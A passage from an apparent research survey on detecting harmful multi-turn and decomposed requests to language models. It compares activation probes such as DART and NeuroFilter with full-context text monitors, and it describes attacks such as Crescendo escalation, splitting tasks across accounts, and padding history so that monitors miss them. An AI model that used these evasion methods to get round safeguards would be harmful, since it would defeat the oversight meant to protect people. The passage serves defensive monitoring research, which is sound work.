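The Qwen results are the hardest to explain by dilution. If added history generally diluted the signal, Qwen's AUROC should fall too, but it stayed almost flat up to seven messages and was highest with the full history. Sheta and colleagues conclude that dilution does not explain these results. I think Qwen is a weak test, because single messages, with an AUROC of 0.561, had hardly any signal to lose. The 95% intervals for single messages (0.535 to 0.589) and the full history (0.567 to 0.616) also overlap. Dilution remains a reasonable explanation for one model and one type of attack, but that does not justify a rule that detectors should ignore history.

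### Probes trained on conversations

The obvious fix is to train on conversations. Sheta and colleagues briefly tried this by building a new reference vector from multi-turn attacks. Its AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.781 for the original vector on the same data. With only 20 attacks and 20 harmless chats, that difference means little.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, offer much better evidence that training on conversations can work, and that ordinary history can hide a signal. Their detector, DART, monitors agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Let hᵢ be the activation vector before the agent receives the i-th segment of context, such as a user message or a tool result, and hᵢ₊₁ the vector afterwards. DART multiplies each change by a direction u, learned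 from harmful and harmless agent sessions, and adds up the results:

Aₜ = Σᵢ (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ)·u = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀)·u.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total measures how far the activations have moved along u since the system prompt. DART raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

But harmless segments also move the activations. On Qwen3-8B, each one shifted the total by about −12.7 on average, so the total tended to fall as a session went on, and a late attack had to offset the earlier decline. The researchers corrected for this by removing from u its component along the average harmless change, and then its components along the main directions in which harmless changes varied.

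On ASEval, a benchmark that inserts malicious instructions into ordinary agent tasks, the correction raised AUROC from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98 across six models. It also raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, with no false alarms on the harmless test sessions. Sessions averaged 6.7 segments, of which 1.8 were malicious.

On Qwen3-8B, the correction improved detection by removing what the harmless segments had added to the total, which largely fixed the dilution. It did not make individual malicious segments easier to recognise, since the AUROC for single segments was 0.697 before and 0.685 after. The directions it removed had mostly tracked position in the session and whether a segment was a tool result or a user message.

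When Sheta and colleagues removed harmless directions from their gradients, AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.704. Their method and DART differ in too many ways to say why, but one plausible reason is that DART learned both its harmful and harmless directions from whole sessions.

ASEval does not test gradual escalation, because the harm is in particular segments. On a second benchmark, where every turn advances a harmful task, the AUROC was at least 0.99 with the correction and nearly as high without it. DART caught every attack on this benchmark, with an average false positive rate of 12%. In both cases, the training and test sessions came from the same benchmark. The researchers compared DART with other defences for agents, but not with a text classifier trained on the same sessions. The results therefore show that the activations carried a usable signal, but the text may have carried one too.

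In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied escalation by running three automated attack methods, including Crescendo, on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built training conversations from 100 pairs of goals, each with a harmful and a harmless goal on matching topics. The probe direction was the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations at the last token of the user's final message. They tested the probe on conversations built from 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals unlike the training goals.

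Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as they went on, most clearly for Crescendo and a related method, ActorAttack. Directions learned from conversations had the highest AUROC overall and were more consistent across layers than those learned from single prompts. The AUROC was generally lower when the researchers reran each model on the current message without the earlier messages.

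This looks like the opposite of what Bullwinkel and colleagues found, but Husieva and Alvarez trained on conversations and read activations from the user's message, while Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on single exchanges and read activations from the response. Where the activations are read may matter by itself. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that harmful and harmless content became harder to separate in the activations as a single harmful answer grew longer.

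Husieva and Alvarez also compared successful attacks with failed ones and found that the direction separating the two was only weakly aligned with the direction for harmfulness. A model's activations can therefore indicate that a conversation is harmful even when the model complies. A probe must detect such cases to be useful as a separate safeguard.

The rising AUROC is weaker evidence because the harmful and harmless test goals differ in subject. The harmful goals concern subjects such as weapons, fraud and abuse, while many of the harmless ones are everyday questions, such as how to cook a turkey or what a national park charges for entry. A longer conversation contains more text on its subject, so a probe that responded only to the subject would also improve with every turn. The training pairs were matched by topic to avoid this, but the test set was not, and the probe was not compared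 with a text classifier to measure how well wording alone separates harmful from harmless conversations.

Early detection also remains an open problem, because separation was weakest in the first turns, when stopping an escalation would be most useful. Text may offer some early evidence, since Ozmen and Majumdar could predict above chance from the first two turns whether an automated attack would later succeed. However, all their conversations were attacks, so they did not test whether early text distinguishes attacks from ordinary chats. *NeuroFilter* (2026) instead tracks how quickly activations change between turns.

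Probes trained on single prompts failed on Crescendo, and probes trained on conversations have a smaller version of the same problem. In Husieva and Alvarez's tests, a direction generally worked best on the attack method it came from. Directions transferred fairly well between Crescendo and ActorAttack, but less well to or from the third method, X-Teaming, whose directions were close to perpendicular to the others. A probe trained on today's escalating conversations could therefore fail on a new kind.

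## System prompts, claimed roles and fictional framing

A single sentence of context can also change whether a request is harmful, without any escalation. Suppose someone asks, "How do I open this model of safe without the combination?" The question may follow a system prompt for a manufacturer's repair technicians, a user's statement that they are a locksmith, or a request for help with a heist novel. Each context gives an innocent reason for the question, but they deserve different weight.

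### Which context should change the verdict

The system prompt deserves the most weight. The operator (the business or developer that runs the service) can require technicians to log in, record their requests and take responsibility for who gets access. Its description of the users is therefore evidence that someone has checked them, though this evidence is only as reliable as the login process. A system prompt can also make a request less acceptable, such as when the service is for children.

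A role that the user merely claims is weaker evidence. Suppose 990 locksmiths and ten burglars ask a public chatbot about the safe. If 594 of the locksmiths mention their trade and two of the burglars pretend to share it, only 2 of the 596 claimants (0.3%) are burglars, compared with 1% of everyone who asks, so the claim is useful evidence of good intent. But if all ten burglars learn that the claim gets them an answer and start making it, they make up 10 of the 604 claimants (1.7%), and the claim becomes slight evidence of bad intent.

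Even then, refusing all claimants would turn away 594 locksmiths to stop ten burglars. Answering is the better policy if the harm from helping one burglar is less than about 59 times the benefit of helping one locksmith. That seems likely for ordinary professional information, especially if it is easy to find elsewhere. It is unlikely for help with a biological weapon, where the harm from helping one malicious user could outweigh the benefit of helping any number of legitimate ones.

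A fictional frame should usually change the verdict less than a system prompt or a claimed role does. If a heist scene contains a working method for opening the safe, a reader can use the method outside the story. A threatening letter between two characters is different, because most of the harm in a threat comes from sending it to a real person. A sensible test is to ask what someone could do with the text after copying it out of the story. This test limits novelists only slightly, since a scene rarely needs steps that work.

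Detectors can easily wrongly flag fiction because crime stories are full of alarming words. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

Schwarz writes the correct label as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text of the request, I is the user's intent and C is the circumstances, including the user's role and authorisation. A detector can use only what the conversation reveals about I and C. Schwarz therefore suggests that policy decisions use authenticated evidence of role and authorisation directly. A provider could pass a verified login to its policy check, so that neither a probe nor a text classifier has to infer the user's role from the conversation.

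### NeuroFilter: when the recipient's role decides

*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) studies requests for private information, where the same disclosure can be appropriate to one person and a violation to another. An AI agent has access to someone's records, and its system prompt states who it is talking to and what that person may learn. The rule is a function ψ(a, ρ), which equals 1 if the agent may disclose attribute a to someone in role ρ, and 0 otherwise. In one scenario, an insurance agent may learn a patient's policy details, current conditions and most recent hospital visit, but not the rest of the patient's medical history. In another, an interviewer may learn which time slots a person has free, but not which are taken.

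For single prompts, NeuroFilter is an ordinary linear probe on the prompt's last token. A prompt is labeled positive if the user seeks something that ψ forbids, even if the agent would refuse to reveal it. In the insurance scenario, accuracy was at or near 100% in all but the first few layers of three models with 20 to 70 billion parameters.

The test was easier than its 16,000 examples suggest, because they combined only 80 prompts with 200 patient profiles. Das and Fioretto kept identical prompt-profile pairs from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the same prompt could still appear in training with one patient and in the test with another, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt.

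Das and Fioretto found no general direction for harm, and they conclude that harmfulness depends on context and that each setting needs its own probe. A probe trained on 4,000 ordinary jailbreak and benign prompts never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance prompts. The probe directions for the insurance and scheduling scenarios were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.

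A simpler explanation is that the two probes learned different subjects, such as medical history and calendar entries. In another experiment that supports this, NeuroFilter trained separate probes to detect which attribute a prompt asked for. Combining the probes for the forbidden attributes identified violations with up to 98.2% accuracy. The recipient's role never changed within a scenario, so recognising a forbidden attribute was enough to identify a violation. A direct test of role would give the agent the same request for a diagnosis twice, once from the treating doctor and once from an insurer with no right to it. NeuroFilter's experiments do not include such pairs.

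### Activation velocity

For conversations, NeuroFilter looks at how each turn changes the activations. Let a(p₁..ₜ) be the activation vector after the model has processed the conversation up to turn t. The activation velocity is

vₜ = a(p₁..ₜ) − a(p₁..ₜ₋₁).

A linear probe trained on these differences gives a weight vector w. NeuroFilter adds up the scores vₖ·w for all turns so far and flags the conversation when the total, called cumulative drift, exceeds a threshold.

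Here is an invented example with two-entry activations that start at (0, 0), and with w = (0.8, 0.6).

| Turn | Activation | Velocity | Velocity · w | Cumulative drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (2, 0) | 1.6 | 3.6 |

With a threshold of 3, NeuroFilter flags the conversation at turn 3, although no single turn adds more than 1.6.

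The name is a little misleading, because velocity affects which weights the probe learns, but the final score doesn't depend on the conversation's route or speed. As in DART, the intermediate activations cancel, and the total is (3, 2)·w = 3.6. A conversation that jumped to (3, 2) in one turn would get the same score.

Das and Fioretto compared the velocity probe with a probe trained on the total displacement since the start. The two performed similarly. The velocity probe caught every Crescendo attack and raised one false alarm on the insurance conversations, while the displacement probe missed two Crescendo attacks but made no errors on the insurance conversations. Das and Fioretto call the comparison preliminary.

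The insurance experiment used 80 conversations of 20 turns, half for training and half for testing. On all three models, the probe caught every test attack within three turns. With the threshold at zero, it also caught every attack by Crescendo and GOAT, another automated method, within five turns, although it was trained on neither. This transfer is encouraging, but the new attackers sought the same private attributes as the attackers in training. On a more varied benchmark, where attackers split harmful requests into innocent-looking prompts, accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%.

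### Did the text baselines see the same context?

Das and Fioretto compared NeuroFilter with Llama Guard 4 and with a set of firewalls built from language models. The table shows their results for the insurance scenario.

| Test | Detector | Attacks missed | Cost to harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 75.7% |
| Single prompts | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0% |
| Conversations | Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% |
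| Conversations | Firewalls | 2.5% | 100% |
| Conversations | NeuroFilter | 0% | Probably 5% |

The paper gives the last figure as 0.05 in a column of percentages. A rate of 0.05% is impossible with only 80 conversations in the whole dataset, but 0.05 as a fraction would fit one false alarm in 20 harmless conversations. The firewalls' 100% is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent could not complete because the firewalls removed details it needed, not a false positive rate.

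Llama Guard received the privacy directive, which specified what the insurance agent was allowed to learn. It is less clear whether it also received the earlier turns, because the paper lists the baselines' inputs as directives, scenario descriptions "and/or" earlier conversation logs. The paper attributes Llama Guard's misses to the harmless appearance of each turn.

A bigger difference is that NeuroFilter was trained on labelled conversations from the same scenario, while Llama Guard was given only a written description of the rule. Das and Fioretto did not train a text classifier on those conversations, so the results don't show that activations were better than text. But a probe can enforce a narrow policy with little delay. NeuroFilter added about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 for Llama Guard.

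### Changing the rule and nothing else

Few studies hold a request fixed and vary only the system prompt. The closest substitute is *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether detectors apply a written rule to a described situation. The rule has the same function as an operator's policy in a system prompt.

Switching only between a permissive and a strict rule would be a poor test, because a detector could rely on the rule and ignore the situation. Sadhu and colleagues first built 208 pairs that switched the rule this way. Probes trained on them reached AUROCs of up to 0.943, but the rule alone predicted every label. A test of roles would have the same flaw if the system prompt mentioned "verified professionals" whenever the request was harmless.

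Their second design pairs each of two rules with each of two situations. In one example, a bank wants to apply simplified checks to a dormant account that holds $2,500.

| Balance limits in the rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 retail, $5,000 institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| $5,000 retail, $1,000 institutional | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each account appears once with each label, so a detector has to combine the rule with the account. The benchmark contains 200 of these sets of four.

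| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.500 |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on this task | 0.616 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B, trained on this task | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, one-token verdict | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, reasoning before the verdict | 0.849 |

The probes did better than the judges that answered at once, so the activations contained some usable information about the combination. But the biggest gain came from letting a text-based judge reason step by step. Sadhu and colleagues tested this judge on only 40 of the 200 sets, and it used much more computation than the one-token judge. Even so, the result shows that a language model can extract the answer from the text, but may fail to when it has to answer at once.

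A guard model's explanation of its verdict can be misleading. Latent Policy Guard, which is designed to follow a policy supplied by the developer, identified the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time. But when researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, only 7.1% of its "unsafe" verdicts changed.

These rules mostly depend on categories and numerical limits, and the largest models in the crossed test had 8 billion parameters, so the results are indirect evidence about roles in system prompts. Larger models may combine a role with a request more easily, particularly if the role requires no arithmetic.

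### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

A general-purpose model can fail in a similar way when used as a full-context classifier. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 language-model judges two kinds of added text: a note explaining an unfamiliar term in the user's prompt, and a changed definition of what counts as unsafe.

The notes helped when they contained information the judges lacked. On 194 English prompts that referred to slang or events from after July 2024, the correct notes raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Notes taken from other prompts had little effect. On prompts in four other languages, even the correct notes did not consistently help, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the regional terms.

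Changing the definition worked much less well. One version classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a neutral request for information. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. Their accuracy was almost the same with or without the standard definition in the prompt, which suggests that they had been relying on what they learned in training.

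The judges adapted to the new definitions more than twice as well when Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort prompts into classes 1 and 2, using the same criteria but without mentioning safety. So at least part of their difficulty came from something about the safety task that made them fall back on their training, not from misunderstanding the instructions.

Giving a text classifier the full conversation may not be enough for it to match probes. If the system prompt says that users are licensed locksmiths, the classifier may still apply the standard it would apply to the public. A test needs to measure how often the verdict changes when the role changes, as well as overall accuracy, because a classifier that ignores the role can still score well if the usual answer is right in most test cases.

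The study doesn't measure how judges use earlier turns or user roles. Its notes explained terms and never changed the correct label. Its judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. *SafePyramid* (2026) gives broader evidence of the same weakness. It tested ten frontier models and five configurable guard models on policies supplied in context and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another. Evaluating each rule separately improved the results.

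Some resistance to new definitions is useful because a judge that accepted any policy in its input would be easy to fool if an attacker could insert one. A judge should ideally follow policy changes from an authenticated operator and ignore a user's message that looks like a policy. Alloula and colleagues did not test whether judges distinguish the two.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

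A role or fictional frame can also make a model less likely to refuse without making the request less harmful. A probe that has learned to predict refusal would then miss the harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers.

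One study compared harmful requests that a model had accepted with harmless ones that it had refused. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused. Many probes read the final position, so they may detect refusal rather than harmfulness.

Grouping alone doesn't prove that the signals are separate. In a post also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers raise the objection that the later position might still represent harmfulness, with the model misclassifying some requests.

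To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if not. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push made the model refuse ordinary harmless requests. This is much better evidence for two representations, because changing each one had a different effect.

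For some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low while the harmfulness signal remained high. In *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), giving QwQ-32B a working role, such as research assistant, similarly moved its activations towards the region associated with not refusing. These results are a reason to train probes on labels for harm rather than on whether the model refused. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions.

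Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This suggests that activations can keep a signal of harm when the wording causes a guard model to miss it. However, every prompt in that group was harmful, so the figures don't measure how often each detector would flag harmless requests that used the same persuasion.

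Tests of fictional frames also lack a control with harmless requests. *RAS* (2026) wraps each of 11 unsafe requests in role-play, an academic pretext or coercive language without changing the underlying request. To test a detector, researchers would also need to put harmless requests in those frames.

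## Requests divided into harmless-looking parts

A user who divides a harmful task into parts may never state the harmful request, whereas a user who escalates over a conversation usually does eventually. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of someone who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Together the answers help the person build a robot, though none of the questions mentions one. A decomposition attack has the same structure but a forbidden goal.

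### A formal definition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack in terms of a harmful goal h and a sequence of sub-requests q₁, …, qₖ. The sequence is a decomposition of h if:

- the sub-requests jointly achieve the goal: q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h;
- no sub-request achieves it alone: qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

Here ⊨ means that carrying out what is on the left achieves the goal on the right.

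The second condition does not guarantee that the parts are harmless, because a sub-request can cause other harm without achieving h. For example, if the goal is to steal a company's accounts, logging in with an employee's password does not achieve that goal but is already a violation. The parts are harmless only if no qᵢ achieves any harmful goal.

The definition also covers tasks whose goal becomes achievable before the last sub-request. In 103 of the 582 harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues use, one to six sub-requests follow that point, so the final message adds nothing essential to the harm.

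### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. Each task started as a single instruction, such as one to tamper with audit records, which GPT-4o divided into three to nine sub-tasks, six on average.

Three guard models classified each sub-task without seeing the original task or the other sub-tasks. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them benign, Granite Guardian 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. On a random sample of 150 sub-tasks, human judgments matched the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time.

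Those verdicts are correct for the individual parts. Adding a row to a database table is routine office work, and a guard that flagged it would block many legitimate users. But a guard can classify all six parts of a task correctly and still let the harmful task through, because the parts are much stronger evidence of harm together than separately.

Suppose one user in a million is pursuing a particular harmful goal that takes four requests, and any other user has a 1 in 100 chance of sending each of those requests for ordinary reasons.

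| Matching requests from one user | Chance that the user is pursuing the goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 99% |

These figures assume that an ordinary user's requests are independent, but often they aren't. A database administrator may need to make all four requests in one afternoon. If one ordinary user in 10,000 sends all four, the chance that a user is malicious after the fourth request is about 1% rather than 99%. A test therefore needs harmless tasks made up of similar parts. DecompBench has only harmful tasks, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms a detector would raise by combining the parts.

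DecompBench shows that little protection remains when a model sees a harmful task one part at a time. Six of the seven agents tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were divided, they refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of cases. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after every part to imitate attackers who use several accounts. The agents could connect the parts only through what earlier parts had left in files and databases, so the experiment does not show whether they would have recognised the harmful goal in a single conversation.

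### Monitors that read all the requests so far

If the parts arrive in one conversation, a detector can read them together. Chen and colleagues proposed such a detector in 2025, along with a dataset of divided tasks called DecomposedHarm. According to Pramod and colleagues, each time a new request arrives, this sequential monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. In a comparison of ten models, a small model with a carefully designed prompt outperformed reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Inserting unrelated harmless requests made the harmful tasks harder to recognise.

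Pramod and colleagues rebuilt Chen's prompts and tested them on a larger benchmark. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless divided tasks from DecomposedHarm. The harmful tasks had a median of seven sub-requests. Gemma 4 26B wrote the agent's replies, its tool calls and the simulated results, producing 1,165 conversations of roughly 30 messages each. A harder set repeats the harmful tasks with an unrelated request inserted in about half of the gaps between sub-requests.

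They tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows results for five of them, all using Gemma 4 26B, on the two sets combined. The last column gives the share of harmful conversations flagged when the monitor is allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUROC | Harmful conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% |
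| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% |
| The whole conversation so far | The overall goal | 0.960 | 96% |
| Quotations that a model picks from the conversation | The agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 93% |
| User messages and tool results (Chen's simplest prompt) | The overall goal | 0.945 | 94% |

The top two rows compare the same model on nearly the same question with and without the earlier conversation, so they isolate the effect of context on text classifiers unusually well. Context raised AUROC by 0.048 and the share flagged by 16 percentage points. On the main set, it raised AUROC by between 0.023 and 0.066 across nine models.

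The gain is modest mainly because the monitor without context already did well. Many of these conversations contain a step that is harmful by itself. Claude Opus 5 labelled the conversations and found a harmful action in 512 of the main ones. In 312 of those, it found a concretely harmful action before the one that achieves the goal. The tasks meet the formal definition, but they are an easier test than tasks whose parts are all harmless.

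The agent's messages may also reveal the harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues gave Gemma the goal while it wrote them, and it sometimes acted on the goal too early. When they rewrote 50 conversations without giving Gemma the goal, the AUROC on the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. However, this check used the monitor for the overall goal, not the single-message monitor, which would depend most on such hints.

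Existing guard models also did fairly well when given the whole conversation. On the main set, Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of 0.913 with its own categories and 0.928 with a policy written for the benchmark, and Qwen3Guard had 0.897. These results can't be compared directly with DecompBench's because the tasks differ, but they show that such guard models can detect divided tasks when they receive more than one part.

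Monitoring of this kind can take little compute. A Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.941 when it judged the overall goal. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was much less efficient. With Chen's prompts, it made Gemma write 49 to 80 times as much text and raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036. It made Qwen3.6 27B write 38 to 113 times as much and slightly lowered AUROC.

Chen's prompts with worked examples had a more serious problem on Gemma, which gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations. No threshold could therefore keep false positives within the 10% limit. One of these prompts still had an AUROC of 0.925, so the failure can't be seen from AUROC alone.

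Inserting unrelated requests between the harmful parts reduced detection only slightly. On Gemma, the share of harmful conversations flagged fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and AUROC changed by at most 0.012. For monitors that read the whole conversation, the input still contained every harmful part, with only a few unrelated requests in between.

### The harm window

A monitor that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones may still flag them at the wrong moment. If it flags only after the agent has sent out stolen data, for example, no one can recall the data. Pramod and colleagues therefore give credit only when a monitor's first flag falls inside a harm window. They define it with three points in the conversation:

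- E is the agent's first message that commits to any concretely harmful action.
- O is its first message that commits to the overall goal.
- O_exec is the first tool call at or after O, which carries out the goal.

The window W = [E, O_exec] has a median length of ten messages. In one 72-message conversation, it opens at message 25, when the agent agrees to send a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when the agent sends stolen data to the attacker. The agent had drafted the email at message 14, but that doesn't open the window because an unsent draft harms nobody.

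AUROC does not measure this timing because it uses only the highest score in each conversation. In the invented example below, the window covers messages 4 and 5 of both harmful conversations.

| Conversation | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Harmful conversations A and B have maximum scores of 9 and 6, and the harmless one has a maximum of 4, so the AUROC is 1.0. But the monitor can't flag both A and B within the window at any single threshold. It flags B only if the threshold is 6 or lower, and then it flags A at message 2 or earlier. A threshold of 8 moves the flag on A to message 4 but misses B.

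The monitors in the benchmark often had this problem. The one that judged the overall goal had the highest AUROC in the table, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 17% of harmful conversations. The share was 43% for the monitor that judged the latest action in context and 50% for the one that worked from quotations. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test conversations. Choosing them on separate harmless conversations lowered the share by about 12 percentage points on average.

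Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, partly because of how the researchers defined the window. It can open only on a message from the agent, but the monitor that judged the overall goal often flagged the user's request just before that message. Counting only the monitor's scores on agent messages raised its on-time share from 17% to 41%. The researchers examined 21 flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document, two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no basis in the conversation.

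The value of an early flag depends on what the provider does with it. A flag during preparation leaves more time to prevent the harm if it triggers a review. But if it ends the conversation automatically, it may also cut off ordinary users who take the same steps. The limit on false positives limits how often this happens, but only for harmless tasks like those in the benchmark.

The benchmark also evaluates the agent's actions rather than whether the user's request is harmful. In one test, the researchers replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. On most models, monitors that evaluated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, all before the refusal. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But up to the refusal, the user's requests were the same as in the harmful version, so a detector of harmful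 requests could reasonably flag them.

### Evidence from probes

Pramod and colleagues tested only monitors that read text. Among probes, NeuroFilter comes closest to addressing this problem, because Das and Fioretto designed its activation velocity to detect gradual steering even when each turn looks harmless.

*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) provides related evidence from agents that type commands into a computer. Before each command, a linear probe reads the activation at the last token of everything the agent has received and done so far. The researchers trained one probe for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using steps from 98 malicious and 96 benign tasks. They kept the training and test tasks separate and wrote some benign tasks to resemble malicious commands. The probes classified individual steps with an average accuracy of 97.3%.

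This result does not show that a probe can infer a goal divided among several requests, because the agent received each malicious task as a whole. That instruction stayed in its context, so a probe could do well by recognising the task. This was made easier by the researchers' use of only two kinds of step from the malicious tasks: those that carried out the attack, labelled harmful, and those where the agent refused or showed caution, labelled harmless. They left out the ordinary preparatory steps, which are the difficult cases in a divided task.

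Luo and colleagues also applied the probe to the step just before each harmful one, and it predicted the harm with up to 96.8% accuracy. Every step in this test came before a harmful action, so the figure is a detection rate and does not measure false alarms. A probe that only detected that the task was malicious would also score well on this test.

Researchers could run a better test with the conversations that Pramod and colleagues built. They could run the conversations through an open model, record its activations, and train a probe and a text classifier on the same conversations. They would also need to separate tasks in which every part is harmless from those that contain an openly harmful step.

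### Parts sent in separate sessions

A probe can combine the parts of a task only if one run of the model processes them all. Suppose one person asks the three robot questions from three different accounts, and in another case three strangers each ask one of the questions in the same words. The model receives the same three conversations in both cases and computes the same activations. Any probe or text classifier that examines one conversation at a time must therefore give the same scores in both cases, regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data.

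*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual parts reveal. It compared parts of dangerous questions that leading models refuse with parts of related questions that models answer freely. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60 on single parts. Fine-tuning it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76, so the wording did contain some clues.

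Brown and colleagues also plotted Llama-3-8B's activations for individual prompts in two dimensions. Jailbreak prompts lay near the refused questions, while most parts of the divided requests lay near the harmless questions. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a trained probe would find, so this is only weak evidence that the activations of single parts reveal little.

If the sessions belong to one account, the provider can link them. Brown and colleagues tested a method that keeps the 30 most suspicious prompts from a user's history of up to 400 and has a language model judge them together. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the fine-tuned Llama Guard. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can push earlier parts out of a list of recent prompts by sending many harmless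 requests. These extra requests still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier they tested.

Linking requests from different accounts is harder. Liao and colleagues propose searching a bank of past queries for ones that could serve the same goal as the current query, and using a language model to judge the group. Ordinary search by meaning works poorly here because the parts of one task can concern different subjects, so they trained a small model to place parts of the same task close together. They tested it on divided tasks with reworded queries. When Llama 3.1 8B judged each query alongside one retrieved query, it detected 50% of the harmful cases. With five retrieved queries it detected 77%, and about 91% of the cases it flagged were harmful.

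The search becomes less reliable when other people ask similar questions. In a bank of 50,000 real chatbot queries, the best match came from the same task 96% of the time. This fell to 77% after the researchers added five similar queries with different goals for each test query. Harmful tasks were the most difficult, and in the hardest version of the test, which also added whole competing tasks, the five search models found a match from the right task for only 51% to 62% of harmful queries. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong match could make an innocent user look dangerous by combining their question with a stranger's.

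Such a bank also requires the provider to keep and search private conversations, and it does not contain queries sent to another company or to an open model on the attacker's own computer. In the attacks that Liao and colleagues study, the attacker combines the answers outside the monitored model, so the provider may never receive a message that reveals the goal. When an attack targets a particular organisation, that organisation may have a better record of it than the provider does. In DecompBench, every part of a task acts on the same databases and files, so the organisation that owns them could see all the changes even if each request came from a different account.

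## Probes and full-context text classifiers in the Gemini and Claude safeguards

Google and Anthropic both use probes to screen requests to their chat models, and researchers at both companies have compared probes with text classifiers that receive the same conversation. Neither group ran a detector on the final message alone, so their results can't show how much the earlier turns helped detection. The studies are more useful for judging what a probe adds to a text classifier that already receives the whole conversation.

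### Training on short prompts and testing on long ones

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose this subject partly because attackers and defenders ask for similar things, so it is hard to block attackers without also blocking defenders. The probes classify only the input, not the model's answer.

The researchers list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They also trained on harmless multi-turn conversations, which they made by joining single-turn ones, but they don't count these separately. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, because adding them made training take 22 times as much compute.

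The test sets differ from the training data on purpose. They include:

- multi-turn attacks, which start with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and escalate until they are explicitly malicious;
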